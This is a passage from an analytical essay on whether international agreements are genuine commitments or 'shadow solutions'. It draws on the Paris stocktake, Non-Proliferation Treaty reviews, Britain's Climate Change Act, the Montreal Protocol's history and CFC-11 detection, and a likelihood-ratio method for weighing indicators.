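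|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Every five years from 2023 | Normally every five years | Every year |
| Independent reviewer | Partly: experts contribute, but governments agree the result | No | Yes |
| Findings about each party | No | Only if no party objects | Yes |
| Duty to respond | Weak: the result "informs" new pledges | No | Yes, by a legal deadline |
| Default | Existing pledges stand | The treaty continues unchanged | Legal limits on emissions stand |
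| Has a review changed an obligation? | No | Once, in 1995 | Yes, in 2019 |

### The Paris stocktake

Under Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, governments assess only their "collective progress". According to the UNEP summary that Desdemona Despair reprinted, 63 countries cut emissions over the past decade, by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion. A collective finding combines the two groups into one total, which every government can call disappointing without accepting blame.

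Article 15 of the Paris Agreement sets up an expert committee to promote compliance in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. Gardiner thinks this wording rules out naming and shaming, and he applies it to the stocktake as well, although in the treaty it describes only the committee. He is right that the stocktake holds no individual country accountable, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, point to Article 13, under which experts review each country's progress toward its pledge and identify where it could improve. These individual reviews are kept separate from the stocktake, which is supposed to raise ambition, and neither process can change a country's pledge.

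The first global stocktake under the Paris Agreement ended in Dubai in December 2023. Governments called on one another to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels but did not assign any country a share of the work. They credited the agreement with driving "near-universal climate action" and noted that warming projections had fallen from 3.7–4.8°C in 2010 to 2.4–2.6°C in 2022. They also acknowledged that countries were falling short, but Gardiner objects that the only remedy they offered was renewed commitment and greater effort.

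The next national pledges were due in 2025, and governments were supposed to take the stocktake into account when writing them. Fewer than a third of parties had submitted one by the end of September 2025, according to NewClimate Institute's *the emissions gap report 2025* (2025). The Dubai decision had also asked countries to strengthen their existing targets for 2030. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* reports that just 13 countries, with less than 1 percent of global emissions, had updated their reduction targets.

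The new pledges did little to lower projected warming. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if governments carried out their pledges in full, down from 2.6–2.8°C a year earlier. Changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of that improvement, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal from Paris to cancel another 0.1°C. That left about 0.1°C for everything else, including the new pledges.

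A year later, about two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges, and UNEP's projection had risen back to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The American withdrawal probably explains part of the reversal. Climate Action Tracker found no change from the previous year in its projection based on 2030 and 2035 targets, and concludes that the round has closed without meaningfully improving the outlook.

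Governments could not even agree to repeat the stocktake's main message. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without an overall pact. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, largely blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, which often criticizes rich countries, and the EU could reply that it was only defending what everyone had accepted in Dubai.

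The talks also failed to produce guidance on what national pledges should contain. Under the draft rules of procedure, an unfinished item automatically goes on the agenda of the next session. The default is therefore more discussion, which benefits governments that do not want to be compared with others.

### Is Paris working, but too slowly?

UNEP's defense of the Paris Agreement rests on more than net-zero pledges. UNEP's 2025 report, in a passage Gardiner quotes, calls the agreement "a pivotal driving force" for climate ambition and action. UNEP also cites lower projected emissions, better governance and accountability, and the rapid spread of renewable energy. Its 2026 report adds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year between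 1990 and the mid-2010s, but by 0.8 percent a year over the past decade.

Gardiner compares this defense to that of a sports coach who calls the team unstoppable before the season, then claims credit for a couple of wins against weak opponents once the playoffs are out of reach. For Gardiner, success would mean preventing dangerous warming.

He also doubts that Paris caused the improvement, since governments may have pledged what they already planned to do. UNEP described 2009–2019 as a "lost decade" because emissions in 2019 were roughly what it had expected without new policies. The projections also assume that current policies will last, although governments can reverse them.

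The slowdown in emissions is real, but UNEP's evidence is mostly about climate action in general. To show that the review works, UNEP would need cases in which a government tightened its pledge because of the stocktake. Projections since 2023 suggest that few large emitters have done so. UNEP could be right that Paris has done some good, even if the stocktake has contributed little.

### An experiment with grades

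Barrett (2015) noted shortly before the Paris conference that, in theory, a review without consequences shouldn't affect behavior. But earlier experiments had found that people respond to approval and disapproval. He and Dannenberg therefore tested a review in the laboratory with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of five.

Each student had 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, so each group had 100 chips. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a catastrophe was certain and cost each member €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the risk by two percentage points, so the risk reached zero at 100 chips. Above 50 chips, contributing another €1 chip returned €0.45 to the student who gave it but €2.25 to the group as a whole. As in the earlier threshold games, this put the students in a prisoner's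 dilemma.

The students first proposed a group target, then made individual pledges and finally contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and everyone could see everyone else's choices. In three of the four versions of the game, the students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and the group could see each student's average grade. The grades did not affect payments. Depending on the version, the students graded one another before contributing, between the two stages or at the end.

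Reviews had more effect on what students promised than on what they gave. Pledges were somewhat higher in all three versions with a review, and targets were significantly higher when grading came before or after the contributions. Contributions barely changed when grading came before them or halfway through. When grading came at the end, groups gave about 69 chips, 19 percent more than the 58 given by groups without a review. The average risk of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 percent, but the difference in contributions was only borderline statistically significant.

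Barrett and Dannenberg found that the review worked indirectly. It led students to propose higher targets. Higher targets went with higher pledges, which led students to expect more of one another. But some students pledged a lot and gave little. Groups that ended with 50 chips or fewer averaged 1.66 "free riders", who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while groups that reached 75 chips averaged 0.09. Other students gave less in the second stage after seeing free riders in their group.

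The grades also show why a reviewer should be independent. When students graded at the end, they gave one another an average of 3.6 but themselves 2.4.

The experiment had only nine or ten groups in each version, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Students also played the real game only once, so the experiment can't show whether reviews work better after several cycles, when people have learned whom to trust. Governments face voters and journalists, which could make a bad grade matter more, but their pledges are much harder to compare than chips. Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that reviews do harm, and they recommend keeping reviews and adding other measures, such as trade arrangements, that give free riders a reason to change.

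### Fifty years of nuclear reviews

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. In return, all members must negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament. They have met roughly every five years since 1975 to review how the treaty is working. By custom they adopt conclusions by consensus, so any government can block criticism of itself.

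The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty continued as before after its review conferences failed in 2015 and 2022. The 2015 conference failed after the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022, Russia alone blocked the final document because it objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which its troops had occupied.

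Even a review conference that reaches agreement may achieve little. In 2000 all the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on thirteen steps toward disarmament, one of which was to preserve the treaty limiting American and Russian missile defenses. The United States withdrew from the missile defense treaty two years later. The thirteen steps were political promises, so the withdrawal didn't break any obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

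The 1995 conference was different because the treaty required it to make a decision. After 25 years, a majority of members had to choose whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. Countries without nuclear weapons could have granted a short extension and demanded more disarmament before granting another. Instead, they made the treaty permanent in return for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests and stronger reviews. Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect. The 1995 review had force because the treaty's future depended on it, and members gave up that leverage when they made the treaty permanent.

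These weak reviews do not make the whole treaty a shadow solution. International inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to build them, and this work does not depend on the conferences. The promise to disarm has no comparable inspectors or deadlines, so it relies much more on the reviews.

### A government that has to answer

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to set a limit on total emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years before the period begins. The Act created the Climate Change Committee, a body of independent experts that advises on these "carbon budgets" and reports to Parliament each year on progress. Ministers must answer each progress report by a date set in the Act. If they set a budget at a level other than the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons.

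Ministers do not have to follow the advice of Britain's Climate Change Committee. The committee has warned against expanding airports without a national plan to manage capacity, but in 2025 the government backed a third runway at Heathrow. In 2024 the committee found that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 target. Opposition politicians and journalists can use a finding this specific to challenge the government, even if ministers reply with excuses.

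The default constrains the government more. If ministers ignore the committee, the carbon budgets and the duty to prepare policies that will meet them remain law. Campaigners have used that duty in court. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net-zero strategy did not give enough detail to satisfy the Act, and in 2024 it ruled that the replacement plan was unlawful too.

The committee's advice has also led to a change in the obligation itself. In May 2019 it recommended that Britain aim for net-zero emissions by 2050 instead of an 80 percent cut from 1990 levels. Parliament changed the law the following month. Ministers had asked for the advice and were open to a tougher target, so the committee may have given them authority to act more than pressure to do so. Even so, its advice let them create a new legal duty less than a year after their request.

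Countries can't easily copy this arrangement in a treaty, because there is no world parliament or court to back it. It is also less secure at home than it looks, because ministers help choose the committee's members and Parliament can repeal the Act. In 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won power.

### Information first, obligations later

Defenders of weak reviews argue that governments will not let outsiders judge them until they trust the process. They say early rounds produce comparable data, show which governments are keeping their word, and make it safer for everyone to accept tighter rules. Similarly, European countries monitored sulfur pollution jointly before they adopted numerical limits, although those limits turned out to require little. The ozone treaty went further by letting members tighten existing controls without ratifying a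 new treaty.

If the defense is right, the review should become more demanding from one round to the next. Reports should become more complete and easier to compare, and findings should start to address individual parties instead of the group as a whole. Parties that receive critical findings should tighten their policies more than similar parties that don't. For example, if 30 of 40 criticized countries strengthen their pledges and only 15 of 40 similar countries do so without criticism, the review is probably having an effect, but if the numbers are 16 and 15, it probably isn't. Within two or three rounds, at least one obligation should also have changed because of a review's findings.

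Parties to the Paris Agreement have completed only one stocktake, so it is too early to rule this out. The second is due in 2028, and the pledges that follow it in 2030. But if a review builds trust, better information should be the first improvement, and governments could not agree in Antalya on what a pledge should contain.

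## How does the Montreal Protocol score on these indicators?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of an environmental treaty that worked, so it is a useful test of the five indicators. If an analyst using them at the time would have dismissed the treaty as a sham, the indicators can give false alarms about agreements that turn out well.

The treaty protects the ozone layer, a band of gas mostly 15 to 30 km above the ground that absorbs ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift up to this layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The main CFCs survive in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years, so the damage continues long after factories stop making them. According to *The emergence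 of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, scientists predicted ozone loss about ten years before they found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and some governments had phased out CFCs in spray cans by 1980.

### Four texts in seven years

In March 1985, two months before scientists announced the ozone hole, governments adopted the Vienna Convention. They promised to take "appropriate measures" and to cooperate on research, but did not limit any chemicals. The Protocol followed in September 1987. It froze rich countries' consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then required cuts of 20 percent from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. Governments tightened these controls in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves both treaties, sets out these changes in its *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that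 Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

| | Vienna 1985 | Montreal 1987 | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC limits for rich countries | None | Freeze, then 50% cut from 1998 | 50% cut by 1995, phase-out by 2000 | 75% cut by 1994, phase-out by 1996 |
| Backloaded? | No burden to delay | Yes | No | Not for CFCs |
| Vague? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Verification or enforcement missing? | Both | Partly | Partly | Partly |
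| Cheap to promise? | Yes | Possibly | No | No |
| Could a review change obligations? | Only through a new treaty | Yes, but untested | Yes, and one had | Yes, and two had |
| Enough to bring chlorine down? | No | No | No | Yes |

The Vienna Convention would have looked like a shadow solution on almost every indicator. Its members could adopt protocols with real controls, so it was not quite an empty institution in Dimitrov's sense. At the conference that adopted the convention, governments asked the UN to prepare for talks on a CFC protocol, if possible in 1987. A careful analyst would have given some weight to that date, but governments could have missed it without breaking any promise.

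The 1987 text also looks backloaded. Measured against 1986 levels, none of the promised cuts were due within five years of signing, so the burden share is zero. This somewhat understates the early burden, because CFC use had been growing and a freeze also required restraint. If use would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year, the freeze would have prevented 19 units of consumption in 1992 for every 100 consumed in 1986, and the full schedule would have prevented 93 units in 1998. That raises the burden share to 21 percent. Five years is a little under half of the schedule, so the score is about 0.45, well below the 1 that a steady plan would score.

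The London schedule scores about 1 on the same measure, and the Copenhagen schedule put the entire CFC phase-out within five years. But governments at Copenhagen backloaded the phase-out of HCFCs, newer substitutes that do less damage to ozone, and set its completion for 2030.

The original Protocol does worst on the last row of the table, where it fails the same test as Kyoto. *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, a booklet that accompanies the UN's scientific assessments, explains that projected levels of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine did not fall until Copenhagen. Even perfect compliance with the 1987 text would only have slowed their increase.

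### What did the Protocol require?

Article 2 contains the controls, and Article 3 sets out how to measure compliance. A country's consumption is its production plus its imports minus its exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it can destroy. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so those exports used up its own allowance. For example, a country that made 100 units, imported 10 and exported 30 would normally have consumed 80. If 20 of the exported units went to countries outside the treaty, its consumption would be 100.

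The base year also made the promise more meaningful than the Helsinki Protocol's sulfur promise. Governments signed in 1987 and measured cuts from 1986 levels, so they could not claim credit for 1970s bans on CFCs in spray cans. But European countries that still allowed CFCs in spray cans could easily make a large part of the 50 percent cut by changing the propellant, as the United States had already done.

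Article 4 bans trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty and provides for limits on products that contain them, such as refrigerators. Countries outside the treaty can be exempted from the ban if they prove that they comply with the controls. Under a later paragraph, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as outside the treaty for that chemical. A government therefore can't expect to trade as before if it joins the original treaty but ignores the amendments.

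Canada left the Kyoto Protocol by giving a year's notice, and a party can leave the Montreal Protocol the same way once it has been bound for four years. But Article 4 would then restrict its trade with the remaining parties in the substances the protocol controls.

Article 5 gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals (under 0.3 kg per person a year) ten extra years to comply. This is also backloading, but the delay has an end date and rich countries had to act first. China and India still stayed out initially. In London, governments added a funding mechanism under Article 10. The Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. UN agencies, the World Bank and individual donor countries carry out the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's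 *Expanding the Watch*.

Governments report their own production, imports and exports each year under Article 7. WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* notes that countries must also license imports and exports, which lets officials compare the seller's records with the buyer's. The Multilateral Fund provides another check. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million in installments to close its CFC plants, subject to audits.

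When governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, it had no procedure for dealing with parties that broke the rules. Article 8 only required them to work one out at their first meeting. They adopted a provisional procedure in London and a permanent one in Copenhagen. A committee of ten parties now examines cases and recommends a response, which can be technical help, a formal caution or the suspension of treaty privileges. A government may report itself, as Russia did in 1995 when it warned that it could not stop making CFCs on time. Other parties restricted its exports, donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. The committee still depends on governments' cooperation. The research institute IISD reports that a dispute over who should fill one of the committee's seats held up the annual meeting in November 2025.

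### How did the reviews tighten it?

Article 6 required governments to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years thereafter, using reports from panels of scientists and other experts. These reassessments continue. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has published the executive summary of its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of the year.

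The 1987 text also had a strong default. The second cut, from 20 to 50 percent, would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted otherwise. Unlike in the Paris stocktake, a few reluctant governments could not stop it by refusing to agree.

Article 2(9) lets governments tighten the controls on chemicals already in the treaty through an "adjustment", which they can adopt by a qualified majority if they can't reach consensus. An adjustment needs no ratification and binds every party six months after official notice, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In practice governments have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that knows it could lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

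The first scheduled review changed what countries had to do three years after they signed. No other instrument discussed so far did this as quickly, and the Protocol's original text allowed such changes.

### What has the treaty achieved?

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the levels before the hole appeared. According to the 2022 assessment, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued.

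The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this recovery, and so to whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades, with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25 percent below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of polar winds enlarged the area where ozone could break down (NOAA, 2026). NOAA estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000, and it still expects recovery later this century.

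In a 2009 simulation, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA found that uncontrolled use of CFCs would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

But these figures compare the treaty with a world that never controls the chemicals. Newman's team assumed that production would grow by 3 percent a year for decades. If the ozone hole had kept growing, governments would probably have acted at some point, with or without a treaty. So the estimates show how dangerous CFCs were, but they are an upper limit on what the Protocol added.

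The treaty also has a gap, because it exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients ("feedstocks"). Negotiators assumed that manufacturing would consume almost all of them. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research in *Nature Communications* that found that this use rose 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 percent of the material escapes, compared with the 0.5 percent negotiators expected. The researchers estimate that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks at their 2025 meeting.

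Funding has also become tighter. An expert panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, although it is 41 to 57 percent of the panel's estimate.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

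CFC-11 was once a common ingredient in insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop making it by 2010, and national reports showed that production had fallen almost to zero. Older foam and equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but emissions should have declined.

Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of such a gas without visiting a factory. They know roughly how fast sunlight destroys it, so they can work out how much new gas must be entering the air:

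emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total amount in the air

Suppose the air contains 5,000 units of a gas and loses 2 percent a year, or 100 units. If the total falls by 50 units in a year, emissions must have been 50 units. If it falls by only 35, emissions must have been 65.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. Changes in air circulation could explain some of the slowdown, but the researchers concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

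Matthew Rigby and colleagues found much of the source the following year. Using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, they calculated that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, which came mostly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because the monitoring network covered too little of the world. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had also found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

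China stepped up inspections and prosecutions. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008–2012 level, according to two 2021 papers from Montzka's and Rigby's networks.

The Protocol's reporting system appeared to work throughout, because governments submitted figures that showed compliance. Scientists outside the compliance system discovered the cheating by measuring the air, and even they needed about six years. An analyst would have been wrong to mark the treaty as "verified" on the grounds that every country had filed a report.

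The episode also counts in the treaty's favor. The emissions fell within about a year of the first paper, without any formal penalty. Measurements alone would probably have achieved less, but the CFC-11 ban was clear enough that nobody could defend the production as legal, and the parties already met every year and could press China for an explanation.

A similar discrepancy has proved harder to fix for HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The American environmental group NRDC dates the gap between reported and observed emissions to around 2014, and cites research attributing 20 to 50 percent of it to eastern and northern China. In November 2026 governments responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily and asking for more scientific analysis, but they couldn't agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that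 have few. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. If so, the Protocol is losing the kind of verification that caught the CFC-11 producers.

### Was the ozone problem simply easier?

Many scholars think the ozone treaty succeeded mostly because acting on the problem suited the governments involved. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Consumers hardly noticed the change. Ozone loss also put current voters at risk of skin cancer. In Gardiner's terms, leaders who cared only about their own generation had reason to do much of what good stewardship required.

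The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this case in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He cited American government estimates that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, or about $1.4 trillion if it adopted the same controls alone. A country in this position isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains by acting whatever the others do. The estimates are weaker evidence of quick rewards, because they count benefits as far ahead as 2165.

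In 1997, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. Richer countries, for example, cut more. Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the original Protocol was largely symbolic and recorded cuts that governments were willing to make anyway.

That finding is plausible for the 1987 text but can't explain the rest of the treaty's history. The data end before the London and Copenhagen controls took effect and before most developing countries had to do anything. Some early cuts may also have been a response to the negotiations, the same difficulty Isaksen found with sulfur.

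The philosophers Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz raised the Protocol again in their 2026 reply to Gardiner's paper on Paris. As Gardiner reads them, they think diplomacy can succeed when the parties' incentives align or can be made to align. Gardiner doesn't dispute that some treaties work. He says many problems involve none of the obstacles in his perfect moral storm, and others involve only some of them or weaker forms of them.

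The phrase "can be made to align" matters here because the Protocol's designers tried to create that alignment. The economist Scott Barrett agrees that ozone had favorable economics, but in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) he gives much of the credit to the trade restrictions. To see how they could work, suppose joining costs a country 3, and each member's trade ban costs an outsider 0.1. With 20 members, staying out costs 2, so the country stays out, but with 40 members it costs 4, so the country joins. Once membership passes 30, every remaining country with these costs is better off joining, and each new member raises the cost of staying out for the rest. If a fund pays 2 of the 3, the turning point falls from 30 members to 10.

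The treaty also could not take effect until at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which helped it start with enough members. The threat of a trade ban was believable because members had a selfish reason to enforce it. Without the ban, production could move to countries outside the treaty and undercut members' own companies.

The order of events fits this account. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the London meeting created the Fund. South Korea, which depended heavily on exports, also joined in 1992. But the timing doesn't prove that money or trade was decisive, because substitutes were also becoming cheaper and the evidence of ozone loss was getting stronger.

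The Kigali Amendment of 2016 helps separate the explanations a little. In it, governments agreed to reduce HFCs, the chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do almost no harm to ozone, but they warm the climate, so cutting them brings no comparable protection from skin cancer. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

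This suggests that the treaty's mechanisms can work without a large and direct health benefit. The evidence is still early, though, and substitutes for HFCs were also available. The first targets are modest. For most developing countries, the first step was a freeze at a level based on their HFC use in 2020–2022 plus an allowance for older chemicals. This gave these countries a reason to use more HFCs in those years, so some of the fall since then may only reflect the end of that incentive.

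The United States and other rich producers probably wanted a treaty because the economics favored one, and it probably became universal because of the trade rules and the Fund. These explanations are connected, because rich countries would hardly have threatened trade bans or paid poorer countries to join if they had not wanted the cuts themselves.

### How much can one success calibrate?

The Montreal Protocol shows that the indicators can mistake a genuine commitment for a shadow solution, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they do. Suppose one analyst thinks a certain feature appears in 20 percent of genuine commitments and another thinks it appears in 80 percent. Finding the feature in one randomly chosen genuine commitment would favor the second analyst by four to one. But people pick Montreal because it is famous for having started weakly and ended well, so even that modest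 inference is too strong. The case also gives no information about how often the indicators miss shadow solutions, because testing that requires known shadow solutions.

Alarm about the Vienna Convention in 1985 wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the critics would have been right if governments had stopped there. A weak text can deserve suspicion even if governments later strengthen it, just as a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain isn't wrong merely because the day stays dry.

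An analyst who checked only for vague targets and distant deadlines would have rated the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols about the same. Both followed a framework convention that had no numerical limits, and both set precise targets about a decade ahead, mainly for rich countries. Neither would have solved its problem as first written.

As signed, the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a date to begin controls, restricted trade with non-parties and let a majority tighten the controls on all parties, while the Kyoto Protocol did none of these. Comparing two treaties on such different problems can't show which provision mattered most. An analyst in 1987 could have found all three by reading the provisions beyond the 50 percent target, and by 1990 could have seen the treaty's review lead to a phase-out.

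## How should the indicators be combined, and where do they mislead?

Most instruments have some of the five features and lack others, as the Montreal Protocol did in 1987. Simply counting them would give a missing penalty, which is almost universal outside trade and finance treaties, the same weight as a rarer and more telling feature. It is better to weigh each feature by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it appears in shadow solutions than in genuine commitments:

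likelihood ratio = share of shadow solutions with the feature / share of genuine commitments with the feature

If 80 percent of shadow solutions and 40 percent of genuine commitments have a feature, the ratio is 2, and finding the feature doubles the odds that an instrument is a shadow solution. Not finding it cuts the odds to a third of their initial value, because 20 percent of shadow solutions lack the feature, compared with 60 percent of genuine commitments.

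To combine several features, an assessor starts with the odds before reading the text and multiplies them by each feature's ratio. Suppose the starting odds are even and an instrument has three features, each with a ratio of 3. If the features are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent.

The result also depends on what share of instruments are shadow solutions, which nobody knows. If the share is one in five, the same three features give an 87 percent probability that an instrument is a shadow solution. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, observe that none of the four problems governments took up at the 1992 Earth Summit (climate change, biodiversity loss, desertification and the state of forests) appears resolved, and name ozone as a partial exception. That is a reason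 to assume a higher starting share for long-term environmental agreements, although some of those that failed may have been genuine commitments.

The probability at which an assessor should raise the alarm depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm would each do. The threshold is 25 percent if a miss does three times as much harm as a false alarm, and 75 percent if the reverse is true. People who share Hourdequin's worry that pessimism can become self-fulfilling will want a higher threshold than those who mainly fear giving governments an excuse.

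### Features with a common cause

The 96 percent figure is probably too high for most real instruments, because the features tend to occur together. Weak political will may lead a government to choose a vague target, refuse inspectors and leave out penalties. If the three always appear together, the second and third add no information, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

Most cases probably lie in between. The table again starts from even odds and uses two features, each present in 60 percent of shadow solutions and 20 percent of genuine commitments.

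| How the two features occur | Shadow solutions with both | Genuine commitments with both | Probability of a shadow solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36% | 4% | 90% |
| Often together | 48% | 10% | 83% |
| Always together | 60% | 20% | 75% |

Several indicators can also share an innocent cause. President Obama needed to avoid a Senate vote on the Paris Agreement, and this led to the word "should", the self-chosen targets and the lack of penalties. An assessor who treated these as three separate signs of American insincerity would be counting the same constraint three times.

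Signs of good faith overlap in the same way. *Beyond the targets* (Averchenkova and Bassi, 2016) gives the example of Germany's commitment to renewable energy, which rested on public concern about the environment, stable prices for each technology and a broad coalition of supporters. These reinforced one another, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated signs would be.

### Checking verdicts against outcomes

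The cases described so far allow a rough check of the indicators. In the table below, an instrument is flagged if a reader would have found at least three of the five features in its text.

| | Led to substantial action | Added little |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) | UN Forum on Forests (2000); Responsible Care's original codes |
| **No alarm** | Tanker equipment rules (1978); Montreal Protocol as tightened in 1990 | Kyoto Protocol (1997); Helsinki Protocol on sulfur (1985) |

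The Vienna Convention is the false alarm, because its members went on to negotiate the controls that its text lacked.

The indicators fail to identify Kyoto as a shadow solution, if Gardiner is right that it was one. It had precise national targets, expert reviews of each country's emissions and a penalty for missing the target. Gardiner recalls that in 2001 David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called it "by far the strongest environmental treaty that's ever been drafted". A reader might have noticed that the cuts were years away and that Russia's promise required no effort, but those are only two features. In 2008 Yvo de Boer, then the UN's top climate official, said that Kyoto had not worked in terms of emission reductions. That was only the first year of the period the targets covered, but the treaty's main weakness, that its targets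 left out most of the world's emissions, had been visible from the start. None of the five indicators measures how much of a problem an instrument covers.

Some cases are neither clearly shadow solutions nor clearly genuine commitments. The indicators would have flagged the Copenhagen Accord as a shadow solution, and it did little to cut emissions, but donors eventually delivered the money they had promised.

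A table like this is a poor basis for likelihood ratios. Its cases were included because their outcomes are known, and such cases tend to be notorious shams or celebrated successes, which are the easiest to tell apart. Suppose a test flags 9 of 10 notorious shams and 1 of 10 celebrated successes. Its likelihood ratio is 9, so a flag raises the probability of a shadow solution from 50 to 90 percent. Among ordinary instruments, the same test might flag 6 of 10 shadow solutions and 4 of 10 genuine commitments. The ratio would then be 1.5, and a flag would raise the probability from 50 to only 60 percent.

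Hindsight makes this worse. Someone who knows that the Vienna Convention led to the Montreal Protocol will easily see promise in the Vienna text. A fair test of the indicators would take every instrument adopted in one field over several years, have people score the texts without knowing what happened next, and then compare the scores with the outcomes.

### Can anyone disprove the charge?

Gardiner expects shadow solutions to become more active as a danger grows, so some progress under an agreement does not refute him. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, he calls his analysis "a bold hypothesis that could have been falsified by events", although it can look unfalsifiable. He says the right comparison is with what governments would do if they wanted to protect older decision-makers, especially the elite, while appearing to make progress.

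That comparison makes the charge testable if the critic works out the benchmark in advance. In the earlier example, emissions would be 100 without a treaty, 85 would be best for people now over fifty, and 40 would protect all future citizens. Emissions of 90 under the treaty would fit Gardiner's charge, but 60 would be strong evidence against it, because people who cared only about their own lifetimes would not cut the extra 25 units.

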